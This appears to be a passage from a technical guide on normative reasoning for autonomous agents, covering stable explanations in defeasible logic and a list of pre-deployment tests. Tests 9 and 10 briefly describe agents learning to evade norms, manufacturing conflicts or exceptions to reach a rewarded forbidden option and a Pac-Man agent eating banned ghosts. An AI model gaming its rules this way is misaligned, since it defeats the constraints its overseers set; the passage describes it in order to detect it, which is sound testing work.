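*Stable Normative Explanations* (Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) defines a normative explanation as a minimal set of arguments that justifies a conclusion. The explanation is stable if it still explains the conclusion whatever further facts come to light. This sense of "stable" is unrelated to stable extensions. The paper uses defeasible logic, which gives a single set of justified arguments. In its version of the credit-licence example, insolvency brings back the ban on offering credit. Insolvency is therefore a stable explanation of why someone may not offer credit, but having a licence is not a stable explanation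 of why they may, since they may turn out to be insolvent.

The same test is useful for the robot. Before infection control issues an order, the pharmacy's order explains why the robot must enter, but this explanation is not stable because adding the fact infectionOrder would undermine it. The program could therefore check for such an order just before the robot goes in. Deciding whether an explanation is stable is coNP-complete, but trying one additional fact at a time takes little computation and will detect many unstable explanations. The test covers only new facts, so even a stable explanation may fail if a new authority issues an order for which the program has no rule.

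### Tests before deployment

Most of these tests need only the rules and a simulator:

1. **Create ties.** For each pair of norms that could conflict, supply facts that make both apply. Check the agent's action, and check every duty that depends on a permission.
2. **Rank the norms both ways.** Give each norm priority in turn and compare the results with what the authorities would expect. Then remove one norm, and check that the other prevails.
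3. **Look for false resolutions.** Make sure that the program does not report an empty recommendation as agreement, or an undecided act as an ordinary permission.
4. **Leave questions unanswered.** Have nobody reply to the agent, and then have two people give opposite replies. The agent should reach its deadline and follow the interim policy.
5. **Interrupt the agent.** Restart it halfway through a task. If it had chosen one extension, it should not switch to another.
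6. **Add a faulty norm.** Include the self-defeating norm permw(x) ⇒ obl(¬x), and check that the program reports the fault.
7. **Add facts one at a time.** See which additional facts change each important decision, and ask an expert whether they should. This often reveals missing exceptions.
8. **Compare encodings.** Have two people, or a person and a language model, encode the same text independently. Run both versions on the same cases and investigate every difference.
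9. **Watch for norm avoidance.** Increase the reward for the forbidden option and retrain the agent. If conflicts or exceptions become more frequent, the agent may be learning to create them.
10. **Run long simulations.** In an early test of 100 games, Pac-Man ate no ghosts under the full ban. With a differently trained agent and 1,000 games, it ate about 43. Record the slowest response as well as the average.
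11. **Audit from the log alone.** Give the log to someone who did not build the system. They should be able to identify the conflicting norms, the policy that the agent followed and anyone who approved the action.
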